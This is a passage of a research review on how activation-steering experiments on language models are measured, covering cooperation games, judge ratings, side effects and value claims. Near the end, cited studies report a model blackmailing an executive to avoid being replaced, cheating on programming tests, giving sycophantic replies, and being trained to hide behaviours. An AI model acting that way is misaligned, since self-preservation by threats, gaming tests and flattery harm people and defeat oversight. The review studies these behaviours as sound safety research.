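In the apology game, the altruism ratings tripled between steering strengths of 0 and 5, while the amount offered rose by only half. Sun and Zhang take this as a sign that the model's language changed more than its behaviour. The comparison is weaker than it seems because ratios depend on their starting points. For example, a rating that rises from 15 to 45 triples and an offer that rises from $60 to $90 grows by half, but both rise by 30 on a scale of 100. An offer that starts above about $33 cannot triple, since the maximum is $100.

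### Sounding forgiving

The results for forgiveness do not have this problem, because the two measures moved in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang built a forgiveness vector in the same way and tested it in eight scenarios. Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in all eight, but the model's choices became less forgiving in the trust games, a game about costly punishment and a game about choosing a partner.

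In the trust games, the other player had previously returned nothing. Without steering, the model tended to sympathise with that player's difficulties and mention the possible profit from investing. With strong steering, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a cautious first step. The description of forgiveness used to create the vector includes being willing to "restore trust after it has been broken", so a judge looking for that trait would find it in such a response, regardless of how much the model sent.

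The amount sent is not a pure measure of forgiveness either, because someone can forgive a person who kept their money and still not lend them more. In the partner game, one candidate has returned a fair share in 8 of 10 earlier games and the other in 2 of 10. Both records come from games with other people, so the model has nothing to forgive, and preferring the reliable partner is ordinary prudence.

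The punishment game gives the clearest evidence against the ratings. In this game, the other player has taken $15 more than their share of a common pool, and the model can pay $5 to make them lose $15. Paying to punish someone is hard to describe as forgiveness. Steering made the model's choices less forgiving, even though the ratings rose.

The experiment's design may have encouraged this. GPT-4.1-mini selected the pairs of responses Sun and Zhang used to build the vectors, and it also rated the steered responses. If it misclassifies warm language as forgiveness, it will select pairs that differ in warmth, and the resulting vector will make the model write more warmly. The same judge will then rate those responses highly. Sun and Zhang acknowledge the possible circularity and recommend human ratings or a different judge. The choices are less susceptible to this problem because GPT-4.1-mini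 only had to identify the decision in each response, which anyone can check.

### Reasons, self-descriptions and predictions

Steering can also change how a model explains a decision without changing the decision. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models questions that contained a cue to the answer, and steered them to be more open about using it. In Gemma 3 12B, the largest of the three models, steering reliably made the written reasoning acknowledge the cue more often, but the model relied on the cue about as often as before. Researchers who measured only the reasoning might have concluded that steering had changed how the model reached its answers.

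A steered model can also change its decision first and produce reasons for it afterwards. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) steered two reasoning models, Qwen3 and GLM, on a tool-use benchmark. One form of steering flipped more than 53% of the decisions in both models, and the models often invented reasons for the new choice. So if a steered model cooperates and says it cares about its partner, that reason may have played no part in its choice.

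Questionnaires have a similar weakness. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) used prompts instead of steering vectors to give models personalities. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score on a standard personality test (estimated effect 3.95), but had almost no effect (0.03) on whether it gave up its answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. The two estimates use different scales, so the informative result is that the second is close to zero. Across 12 models and several tasks, about 24% of the associations between self-described traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Only 52% of those were in the direction that studies of people would predict, which is about the rate expected by chance. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of associations were in the expected direction, so the gap between self-description and behaviour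 may vary between models.

Self-description and behaviour may depend on partly separate directions inside a model. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), removing the directions linked to self-reports preserved 92 to 97% of the effect that two kinds of steering had on risky choices. A steering vector could therefore improve a model's answers to a questionnaire about cooperation without changing its moves in a game, or the reverse.

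The model's predictions are more useful because they help separate concern for others from optimism about how others will behave. Sun and Zhang also built vectors for the expectation that others will be altruistic or forgiving, then asked the model to predict how much the other player would give it. These expectation vectors changed the predictions more than the original altruism and forgiveness vectors did, and more consistently in the intended direction. The altruism vector therefore probably represents more than optimism. Measuring how the expectation vectors change the model's own gifts would show whether optimism alone can make it more generous.

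### What each measure captures

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Small changes in the preference between two answers | The model may be about to write neither answer |
| Generated move | What the model actually does | A small shift can flip every move, and a large one can flip none |
| Money given | The size of a sacrifice | Fear of refusal, appetite for risk or a habit of naming larger numbers can also raise it |
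| Own payoff | What cooperation costs or earns the model | Exploiting a cooperative partner raises it |
| Joint payoff | The benefit to the players together | It can rise while one player loses heavily |
| Distance from equilibrium | How far play departs from a game-theoretic prediction | Mutual cooperation and one-sided exploitation can be equally far away |
| Questionnaire answer | How the model describes itself | The description may not predict its choices |
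| Judge's rating | Qualities of open text that are hard to count | Persuasive language can raise it without a change in conduct |

Some of these weaknesses come from the task, not the measure. A sum of money is easier to interpret when the model chooses between fixed options. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a dictator game of this kind, with 240 pairs of payoff splits, and scored the choices for self-interest, competitiveness, dislike of unequal shares and concern for the total. For example, a choice between $50 for each player and a split that gives the model $45 and the other player $100 would separate generosity from a preference for equality. It would also prevent a vector from working just by making larger numbers more likely.

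### From a probability to a move

Steering at α = +5 raised Llama-3-8B's average probability of cooperating from 0.393 to 0.509 in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment. Suppose, for simplicity, that every prompt has exactly the average probability. The size of the effect then depends on how the model turns probabilities into moves:

| Measure of cooperation | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
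| Probability | 39% | 51% | 12 points |
| Moves sampled at a temperature of 0.7 | 35% | 51% | 16 points |
| Most likely move | 0% | 100% | 100 points |

The middle row uses a temperature of 0.7, the setting at which Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had their models play full games. This divides the gap between the two words' scores by 0.7 before the model converts it into a probability, which exaggerates whichever preference the model has. In the last row, the model always picks the more likely word, so it goes from never cooperating to always cooperating.

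Prompts differ, so the average probability of cooperation doesn't determine on how many prompts the most likely move changed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report that "Defect" was the likelier word on every prompt before steering. A steered average of 0.509 over 50 prompts could mean that all 50 now slightly favour cooperation, or that one prompt has a probability of 0.999 and the other 49 remain at 0.499, so the most likely move changes on only one.

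The same push can also seem to do nothing if we look only at the model's most likely move. It moved the gap between the scores by about 0.47. If the model had started with a 5% probability of cooperating, an equal push would have raised it only to about 8%, and the most likely move would still have been "Defect". *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found the resulting pattern in a personality test with two options per question, where the answers changed in steps as the steering strength rose.

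Generated text can hide a partial success in the same way. In a 2024 experiment, researchers steered Llama 2 7B Chat to be short-sighted and asked whether it wanted a new car now or a better one in a year. The model chose to wait, but at the word that determined its answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them. Another random draw could therefore easily have produced the short-sighted answer. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words expressed a preference for having the car now.

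Probabilities show the shifts caused by steering better than moves do, but they cannot replace moves, because Lekeas and Stamatopoulos got clear probability readings even where the steered model wrote gibberish.

### Who the opponent is

In a repeated game, even a player's moves can't be interpreted without information about the opponent. For example, a player who always cooperates and one who plays tit for tat might each play ten rounds against each of three opponents: one that always cooperates, one that always defects and one that chooses at random with equal chances. The first player's overall cooperation rate is 1.00. Tit for tat cooperates in all ten rounds with the cooperator, in only the first round with the defector, and in 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 rounds on average with the random player, so its overall rate is (1.00 + 0.10 + 0.55)/3 = 0.55.

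The table adds a player that ignores its opponent and cooperates 55% of the time, and one that always defects. The points are expected totals over the 30 rounds, using the earlier payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

| Player | Overall cooperation | With the cooperator | With the defector | Own points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 45 | 165 |
| Tit for tat | 0.55 | 100% | 10% | 61 | 129 |
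| Cooperates 55% of the time | 0.55 | 55% | 55% | 65 | 138 |
| Always defects | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 90 | 105 |

Tit for tat cooperates as fully as the unconditional cooperator when its partner cooperates, and differs mainly in defecting against partners who defect. Its overall rate is still only about half as high, and that rate does not separate it from the player who ignores its opponent. A steering vector that moved a model from tit for tat to unconditional cooperation would raise the overall rate from 0.55 to 1.00, and most of the gain would come from cooperating with players who do not cooperate in return.

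Which player ranks best depends on whether we count joint points or only the player's own. Unconditional cooperation produces the most joint points, although 50 of the 165 go to the constant defector in rounds where the cooperator scores nothing. Constant defection scores the most points for the player itself, because none of the three opponents reacts to it. Ong and colleagues used these three kinds of opponent in their first set-up, so a self-interested player would have defected in every round. The model's own payoff is more informative when opponents respond to its moves. Against tit for tat, ten rounds of cooperation score 30 points and ten rounds of defection score 14. Affonso used a wider range of opponents, with 13 fixed strategies that included tit for tat, a version that forgives 10% of defections, and one that punishes repeated defections with increasingly long runs of defection.

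Researchers can also measure how a player responds to the previous round. Payne and Alloui-Cros calculated the probability of cooperating after each of that round's four possible outcomes. Tit for tat would have a probability of 1 after the opponent cooperated and 0 after the opponent defected, while the player who ignores its opponent would have 0.55 after all four outcomes. In one of their tournaments, when an opponent exploited one language model, the model cooperated in the next round 47.3% of the time, while another model did so only 3.6% of the time.

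Researchers define such measures differently, so their definitions need checking. Ong and colleagues count forgiveness when a player cooperates after its opponent resumes cooperating. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) counts it when a player cooperates immediately after its opponent defects. Tit for tat always forgives under the first definition and never forgives under the second. Under the second definition, the rates of forgiveness and retaliation must add up to one, so a rise in forgiveness and a fall in retaliation are the same result.

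Distance from equilibrium loses even more information. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's measure is about 1.41 when one player always cooperates and the other always defects. It is also about 1.41 when each player cooperates at random in 71% of rounds. The cooperator earns 0 points per round and the defector 5 in the first case, while each player averages about 2.6 in the second.

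The distance from equilibrium can also be zero when one player exploits the other. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had two copies of Llama-3-70B always play their most likely move, both alternated between heads and tails in step, and one copy won all 50 rounds. The distance was 0.00 because each copy had chosen heads exactly half the time. The measure also compares play with the equilibria of a single round, so constant mutual cooperation gets the largest possible distance, even though cooperation can be an equilibrium when another round is always possible.

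### Multiple-choice answers and open text

The experiment with the car comes from Pres, Ruis and colleagues' *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), an early critique of how researchers evaluated steering. They argued that a good evaluation should use open-ended text, account for the model's probabilities, allow comparisons between behaviours and include a suitable baseline. In their main example, on corrigibility, they used CAA to make Llama 2 7B Chat more willing to accept correction, then asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. When the question listed "yes" and "no" as options, the model agreed. Without the list, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

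Pres and colleagues ran a more systematic test, using GPT-4 to write two continuations for each of 50 open-ended prompts, one showing the target behaviour and one opposing it. They measured how steering changed the likelihood of each on a rescaled logarithmic scale, concentrating on the examples where the unsteered model tended least towards the target behaviour. Steering towards corrigibility lowered the likelihood of the opposing continuations by 0.04 on average, but it also lowered that of the desired ones by 0.01. Steering towards short-sightedness lowered the opposing continuations by 0.05 and the short-sighted ones by 0.02. Measuring only the gap between the two would have made this look like a success, even though steering made the short-sighted text less likely.

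One study concluded that contrastive activation addition (CAA) worked less well than earlier papers had reported. However, its test was limited because it used continuations written by GPT-4, which may be unlike anything Llama 2 would write. Later studies let the steered models write their own answers, and found that the measured effect of steering can be larger on either multiple-choice questions or open text.

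*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used three LLM judges to score open-ended answers from two Llama 2 models steered with published CAA vectors. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but no clear effect on open answers. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score, yet it made the open answers more sycophantic. Multiple-choice tests can therefore overstate a vector's effect on open answers, but they can also miss it.

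Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, choosing layers and strengths with two-option questions. A judge then scored open answers for three of the behaviours on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
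| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it increased it by about the same amount, which suggests that steering disturbed the model generally. The other four behaviours included coordination with other AI systems, which is the closest to cooperation in games, but Raj tested it only with two-option questions.

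*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared control over what a model expresses, how it expresses it and the specific form this takes. Control often got worse as the request became more specific.

Even within multiple-choice questions, the score may depend on which letter labels each answer. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about social norms in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected", so a vector towards "expected" conduct was also a vector towards the letter C. They then reassigned the letters and applied the same vectors. Under all five new assignments, the vectors caused a larger shift towards the original letters (3.0 to 4.1 on a logarithmic scale) than towards the original meanings (−1.0 to 2.2).

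This is the closest parallel outside games to renaming "Cooperate" and "Defect". On a different set of moral judgements, however, the vectors mostly followed the meaning. The effect also almost disappeared when Gao and colleagues recorded the internal states at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the answer options. A researcher who builds a vector from cooperative and uncooperative answers could take the same precaution, or vary which label stands for cooperation.

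### How far to trust a judge

Scoring open text usually requires a judge, and LLM judges vary widely in how closely they agree with people. Yang and colleagues relied on an earlier check of the kind of judge they used, in which five people each rated 30 steered texts. The judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.58, about as well as the human scores correlated with one another (0.57). *MetaSteer* (2026) reported agreement of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and one human rater on 50 texts. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher correlation of 0.93 on 180 responses. They used three judges with a fixed scoring guide and compared them with human scores in which a third person had settled disagreements.

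A judge whose ratings agree with people's reads a text much as a person would, but the text may still be a poor guide to how the model acts. A human reader might also have given a high forgiveness rating to the model that wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent $30.

The effects of steering are also hard to measure because it often changes several qualities of a text at once. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that LLM judges often confuse distinct qualities, such as fluency and relevance. If strong steering makes a response less fluent, a judge may rate it as less altruistic for that reason alone. *MetaSteer* also warns of bias in steering studies, where the same model often generates and evaluates the texts.

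### What to report together

A claim that steering made a model more cooperative in a repeated game needs at least these measures, each with and without the vector and with random vectors of the same length:

- **Probabilities and moves:** the probability of each move, the share of all probability that the listed moves have together, and the move the model writes after any reasoning.
- **Cooperation by opponent:** separate rates against a constant cooperator, a constant defector and an opponent that responds, such as tit for tat.
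- **Payoffs:** the model's own total and the joint total for each of those opponents.
- **Other labels:** the same results with neutral names for the moves and with the names swapped.

A study that also claims steering changed the model's reasons should add ratings from a judge that had no part in building the vector and does not know which responses came from a steered model. It should report these ratings and the model's choices separately. Studies can leave out distance from equilibrium, since readers can calculate it from the players' cooperation rates. They can also leave out questionnaires, unless the claim is about how the model describes itself.

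None of the main experiments on games covers the whole list. Sun and Zhang found the conflict over forgiveness by reporting choices and ratings side by side, but they tested the altruism vector in only one round of the prisoner's dilemma. One round can't show whether the steered model would have kept cooperating with a partner who always defected.

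## Reliability, side effects and comparison with training

A vector that raises cooperation on average can still lower it on many individual prompts, and these failures accumulate in a repeated game. A model that cooperates in 95% of rounds, independently in each, has only a 60% chance of cooperating in all ten rounds of a game. A partner that plays GRIM stops cooperating permanently after one defection. Steering can also have unintended effects on other behaviour. Training can have both problems too, so the choice between steering and training depends on which has them less.

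### How often steering pushes the wrong way

Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that steering moves the model away from the intended behaviour on many inputs, even when the average effect is in the right direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). They applied CAA to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's personality, its views on politics and ethics, and potentially dangerous behaviour. For each set, they built a vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

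Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, meaning that it lowered m, the score of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the score of the other answer. The share ranged from 3% in the best set of questions to 50% in the worst.

Steering can lower m without changing the model's answer. If m falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the probability of the intended answer falls only from 88% to 87%, but the input still counts as a failure. The figure of one third therefore counts all inputs on which steering lowered m, whether or not the answer got worse.

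Braun and colleagues also tried seven kinds of prompt for building the vectors. None worked clearly better than the others, although vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07. Two vectors nearly at right angles can therefore steer the same behaviour about equally well. This weakens one argument against Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's cooperation vector, that it was almost at right angles to the vectors they extracted later. Those vectors also had different effects on the model's choices, which is better evidence against it.

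Two geometric properties predicted which behaviours were hard to steer. The first is how closely aligned the activation differences are before CAA averages them. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and two questions about one behaviour give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), while two questions about another give (1, 3) and (1, −3). Both pairs average to (1, 0). This average has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with each difference in the first pair but only 0.32 with each in the second, where it leaves out most of what separates the two answers to each question.

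The second property is how far apart the activations for the two kinds of answer lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. The activations formed two separate clusters for behaviours that were easy to steer and overlapping clusters for the others. Better agreement and wider separation were each associated with larger average effects and fewer cases where steering pushed the model the wrong way.

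Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single direction is too simple to represent many behaviours. It uses the same model and the same 36 sets of questions, so it does not independently confirm the pattern.

A researcher can calculate both properties from the training examples before steering, which would be an easy check on a cooperation vector. Reporting results for individual prompts would also help, since Chojnacki's average for the good-faith feature, for example, could include histories in which defection became more likely.

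### What else changes

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, measured the side effects of steering on 18 datasets. The benchmark first appeared in 2025 under the name SteeringControl. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to stop refusing harmful requests, to make fewer false statements or to show less social bias, then tested behaviour they had not targeted. Their measure of side effects is

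side effects = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Squaring the changes prevents gains from cancelling losses. If one of nine scores falls by 30 percentage points and the others don't change, the result is 10 points, the same as if all nine had moved by 10.

Side effects were largest for social behaviour and for moral and political judgement, at more than 10 points in Llama and about 5 in the other two models. They stayed below 2 points for reasoning. A test of general ability can therefore miss the changes that matter most here, so the steady MMLU scores in Yu and colleagues' experiment do not show that their vectors did not affect other social behaviour.

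In the worst case, a social behaviour worsened by 76 points. Suppressing refusals lowered accuracy on short moral dilemmas by up to 26 points. The loss was severe in Llama but negligible in Qwen, so suppressing refusals does not always damage moral judgement.

These figures are only indirect evidence about cooperation vectors. The "social behaviours" were flattering users, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits and prolonging conversations. Siu and colleagues never steered morality. The two methods that suppressed refusals well work by removing a direction from the model's state, so activation addition may have different side effects.

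Steering only when a prompt resembles the intended kind of case usually reduced the damage but did not always prevent it. When the researchers steered Llama this way to make it contradict its source text less often, the model still became more biased, less accurate on the moral dilemmas and more likely to answer harmful requests.

### One honesty vector in four settings

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, provide the best evidence that a vector can have broad effects. They built an honesty vector for Llama-3.3-70B from 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a final instruction to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. They trained a classifier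 on the resulting activations to obtain a direction v of length one and a threshold t between honest and dishonest states.

Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. Herbster and colleagues' two projection-aware methods first calculate ρ = h · v, the position of the token's state along the honesty direction, and leave the token alone if ρ is above the threshold. Otherwise, one method moves the state to a target s in the honest range:

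h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

The other reflects it across the threshold, with α = 1 giving an exact mirror image:

h′ = h + 2α(t − ρ)v

Suppose honest states average 4 along this direction, dishonest states average −4, and the threshold is 0. Three tokens would then move as follows:

| Position before steering | Add the average gap of 8 | Move to a target of 4 | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
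| −0.5 | 7.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The target method resembles Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's clamping but applies only below the threshold. Reflection barely changes a token just below the threshold, while ordinary steering pushes an already honest token far beyond the usual range.

Herbster and colleagues then applied the same vector to tasks unlike the ones it came from. MASK is an honesty benchmark whose prompts push the model to lie. In the game Among Us, two impostors deceive the other players, the crewmates, and the researchers steered only the impostors. The last row shows results for a copy of the model that fine-tuning on risky financial data had made less honest in general.

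| Measure | Unsteered | Target method | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Games won by the crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Honesty on MASK after the fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

In a fourth test, an investigating agent used the vector to question models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours. The agent uncovered about 80 to 90% of the behaviours, compared with about 40% for the honesty-steering tool in the original benchmark.

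This is better evidence of transfer than the money games, because a confession, a benchmark answer and a move in Among Us have no answer format in common. The result for the fine-tuned model is especially useful, since the vector came from the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had lowered honesty from 56.3% to 46.2%, but steering raised it well above its original level, so it did more than undo the damage. The honesty score also does not show whether steering removed any other harmful behaviour.

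With the honesty vector, the target method reduced Llama's general ability because it also moved the model's states on neutral text, which often lay near or below the threshold. Reflection preserved general ability best but raised honesty less. Ordinary steering reduced performance on all three ability tests, even at the strengths chosen as best for honesty, and made the model repeat itself most in long conversations.

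This loss of ability makes the Among Us result harder to interpret. Impostors who confess will lose, but so will impostors who play badly, and the target method produced both the most crewmate wins and the greater loss of ability. The gain under reflection, from 49% to 80%, is more convincing because reflection reduced ability less. Herbster and colleagues also built a vector for compassion. Applying it to the same four tasks would show whether the effects depend on honesty in particular or would follow from any push towards good conduct.

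### Steering and training on the same values

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it might have wider effects than adding a vector. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, compared the two methods on Schwartz's ten basic values. They wrote 594 statements expressing these values and had three models rate each statement from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on its own ratings, but changed the rating of every statement about that value to 1. They trained a control copy in the same way on the unchanged ratings.

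The fine-tuned copies rated the target value 2.3 to 2.6 points lower on statements they had not seen, while their ratings for other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points. The harder test used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the poster. GPT-4o chose the relevant value and the expected verdict for each post, and two people who checked a sample generally found its choices reasonable.

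Nie and colleagues measured

gain = change in P(expected verdict) − change in P(opposite verdict) + ½ × change in P(third verdict)

Moving 5 percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one therefore counts as a gain of 10. The other methods in the comparison were CAA, applied in two ways, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. These are the average gains:

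| Model | Fine-tuning | DPO | CAA on attention output | CAA on whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

Fine-tuning clearly did best, but changing the weights cannot be the whole reason, because DPO changes them too and did no better than steering. The training material may explain part of the difference, since DPO and CAA both relied on opposing statements written by a language model, while fine-tuning needed only the original statements and a number. CAA is also a simple method, and Yang and colleagues found that trained vectors generally work better.

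Fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended value. A copy that had become more inclined to blame everyone would show a gain wherever blame was the expected verdict. The largest gain was 60.7, for security in Qwen, and comparing it with the same copy's verdicts on posts about other values would help show whether only that value had changed.

Fine-tuning can be as sensitive to the choice of examples as steering is. Lowering the ratings for conformity moved verdicts slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Many of the conformity statements were about following rules or showing restraint. When the researchers rewrote them to describe actions, fine-tuning produced gains of 2.0 to 3.6. The opposite rewriting reduced the gains for three other values, and for universalism in Qwen it turned a gain of 14.6 into a loss of 11.8.

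In a further test on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, copies of all three models scored fewer points when trained to give less weight to achievement. Training them to give less weight to power had inconsistent effects. The first result shows that survey answers can affect a series of choices, though the games' goal closely matches the value of achievement.

### Training moral choices with rewards

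Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its choices instead of showing it the right answers. Tennant and colleagues used it in 2024 to train models in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with separate rewards for utilitarian and deontological conduct. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) report that this training carried over to similar games, but argue that the long training and the similarity of the test games make it hard to tell how far the models generalised.

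An and Du trained Qwen3-4B on written dilemmas instead. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the choice that utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics would each favour. The reward was 3 points for the choice that fitted the target theory, minus 1 point for the other choice, and up to 2 more points for using the theory's vocabulary in the reasoning. An and Du trained on 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed and tested on 50 others. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not improve on the starting score of 0.586.

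The test prompts named no theory, so the model had learned something that it applied without being told to. But the scores exaggerate how much its choices changed. If s is the model's rate of agreement with a theory, the score is

score = e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the three theories)

where a small τ magnifies differences. With τ = 0.1, for example, agreement rates of 90%, 50% and 50% would give the first theory a score of 0.96. An and Du also report the best score reached at any point in training. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then fell.

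The order of the options could also offer a shortcut. Across all 680 dilemmas, the second action is the utilitarian choice in 41.3% and the deontological choice in 25.1%. This gap of about 110 dilemmas must fall entirely within the 171 where the two labels differ, so the utilitarian choice is the second action in at least 64% of those. Unless the prompts shuffle the options, a model that had only learned to choose the second one would look fairly utilitarian.

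The new dilemmas also came from the same collection as the training dilemmas, so this was a narrower test than moving from survey ratings to Reddit posts, or from confessing a mistake to playing Among Us. On present evidence, training does not always generalise further than steering. To compare the two directly, researchers could train one copy of a model to cooperate, steer another, and have both play games with neutral labels.

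### Steering a frontier model

Most experiments on games used open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, and larger models might resist steering or respond differently. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time. To get a vector for each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt that emotion and averaged its activations. They then subtracted the average over all emotions to remove what the vectors had in common.

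In one test, the model works as an email assistant at a company. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The table shows the rates when the researchers added or subtracted a vector with 5% of the residual stream's average length:

| Vector | Subtracted | Added |
|---|---|---|
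| Desperate | 0% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 0% |

Fairly weak steering can therefore change what a large model does over several steps, not only its next word. Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect does not depend simply on whether the emotion is pleasant.

However, the blackmail rate can fall without the model behaving better. Moderate steering towards anger raised the rate, but stronger steering lowered it because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it as a threat.

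Sofroniew and colleagues also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when they subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70% when they added it. In one example they print, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its writing. A judge rating only the text's tone would have missed the cheating, just as the ratings in Sun and Zhang's experiment did not reflect the model's less forgiving choices.

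Adding the "calm", "happy" or "loving" vector also made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it made the model harsher. One user claimed to make paintings that predicted the future and was afraid to paint disasters. The unsteered model politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test, but with the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings "a profound gift".

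## What successful steering would prove about a model's values

After a successful steering experiment, it is natural to say that the model now cares more about honesty, fairness or other people. Spelled out for a value V, the argument runs as follows:

1. A researcher built the vector from a contrast in V.
2. Adding the vector moves the model's behaviour towards V.
3. The movement carries over to new situations.
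4. So the model represents V, and steering has changed how far V guides it.

The fourth statement could be false even if the first three are true. The argument is therefore an inference to the most likely explanation, and it is only as strong as the evidence against the alternatives.

### Testing each step

The contrast in step 1 nearly always includes more than V. Telling a model to reason as a Kantian also tells it to use ethical theory, which is why Xu and Sun's Kantian and utilitarian vectors were interchangeable. Xu and Sun conclude that a vector's name describes how researchers built it. They compare this problem to one in psychological testing, where an anxiety questionnaire is valid only if it measures anxiety better than it measures related traits.

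Step 2 has the best support, as long as "behaviour" means the model's choices rather than how it sounds. Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector made the model sound more forgiving, but some of its choices became less forgiving.

Step 3 requires the effect to carry over in the right direction. In Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiments, the vector that moved the model toward "Cooperate" in the prisoner's dilemma (correlation with steering strength 0.93) moved it away from "Stag", the cooperative choice, in the stag hunt (−0.82). They count this as a successful transfer because the two correlations are almost equally strong, and they infer that the vector does not merely encode the word "Defect". That may be right, but the result is a counterexample to step 3. Zhang and colleagues' vector is better evidence because it raised gifts, investments and contributions to a common pot.

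Step 4 makes two claims. The first is that the model represents V. This claim is weak by itself, because any model that can explain Kant's ethics represents Kant's ethics in some sense. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the same represented content could be a goal, a belief, a probability estimate or a supposition. For example, a model might aim for the other player to do well, expect it, or assume it while writing as a kind character. A vector made from instructions to act altruistically could strengthen any of these. Sun and Zhang found partly distinct vectors for the model's own altruism and the altruism it expects from others, so researchers can begin to separate goals from expectations.

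The second claim, that steering changed how much V guides the model, assumes that V can guide the model at all. Steering may instead have added an influence that does not affect the model's ordinary choices.

### Changing several things at once

According to the philosopher James Woodward, whom Xu and Sun cite, an experimenter can conclude that a variable caused an effect only if the intervention changed the outcome through that variable alone. Baumgartner and Gebharter call an intervention "fat-handed" if it also changes another variable that affects the outcome, as a thick finger might press two keys at once.

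The stag hunt shows how this can mislead. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who gives the partner's points a weight of w should hunt stag if the probability q that the partner does so is above 3/(4(1 + w)). Suppose a vector named "concern" slightly raises both w and q:

| What changes | w | q | q needed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Hare |
| Concern only | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | Hare |
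| Expectation only | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | Hare |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | Stag |

An experimenter would see the model switch to the stag and might credit its greater concern, although neither change would have been enough alone.

A steering vector might raise cooperation by making the model expect its partner to cooperate. To rule this out, the prompt for a single-round prisoner's dilemma could state that the partner has already cooperated. A selfish player would still defect, and optimism about the partner would make no difference. If the vector still raised cooperation, it would have to work in some other way, such as by increasing the model's concern for the partner, its wish to reciprocate or its tendency to produce the word "Cooperate". Giving the two moves neutral labels would test the last of these.

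### A pathway the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that an intervention can produce exactly the expected behaviour through a pathway that is normally inactive. They studied patching along a single direction, which replaces one component of a model's internal state with its value from another run.

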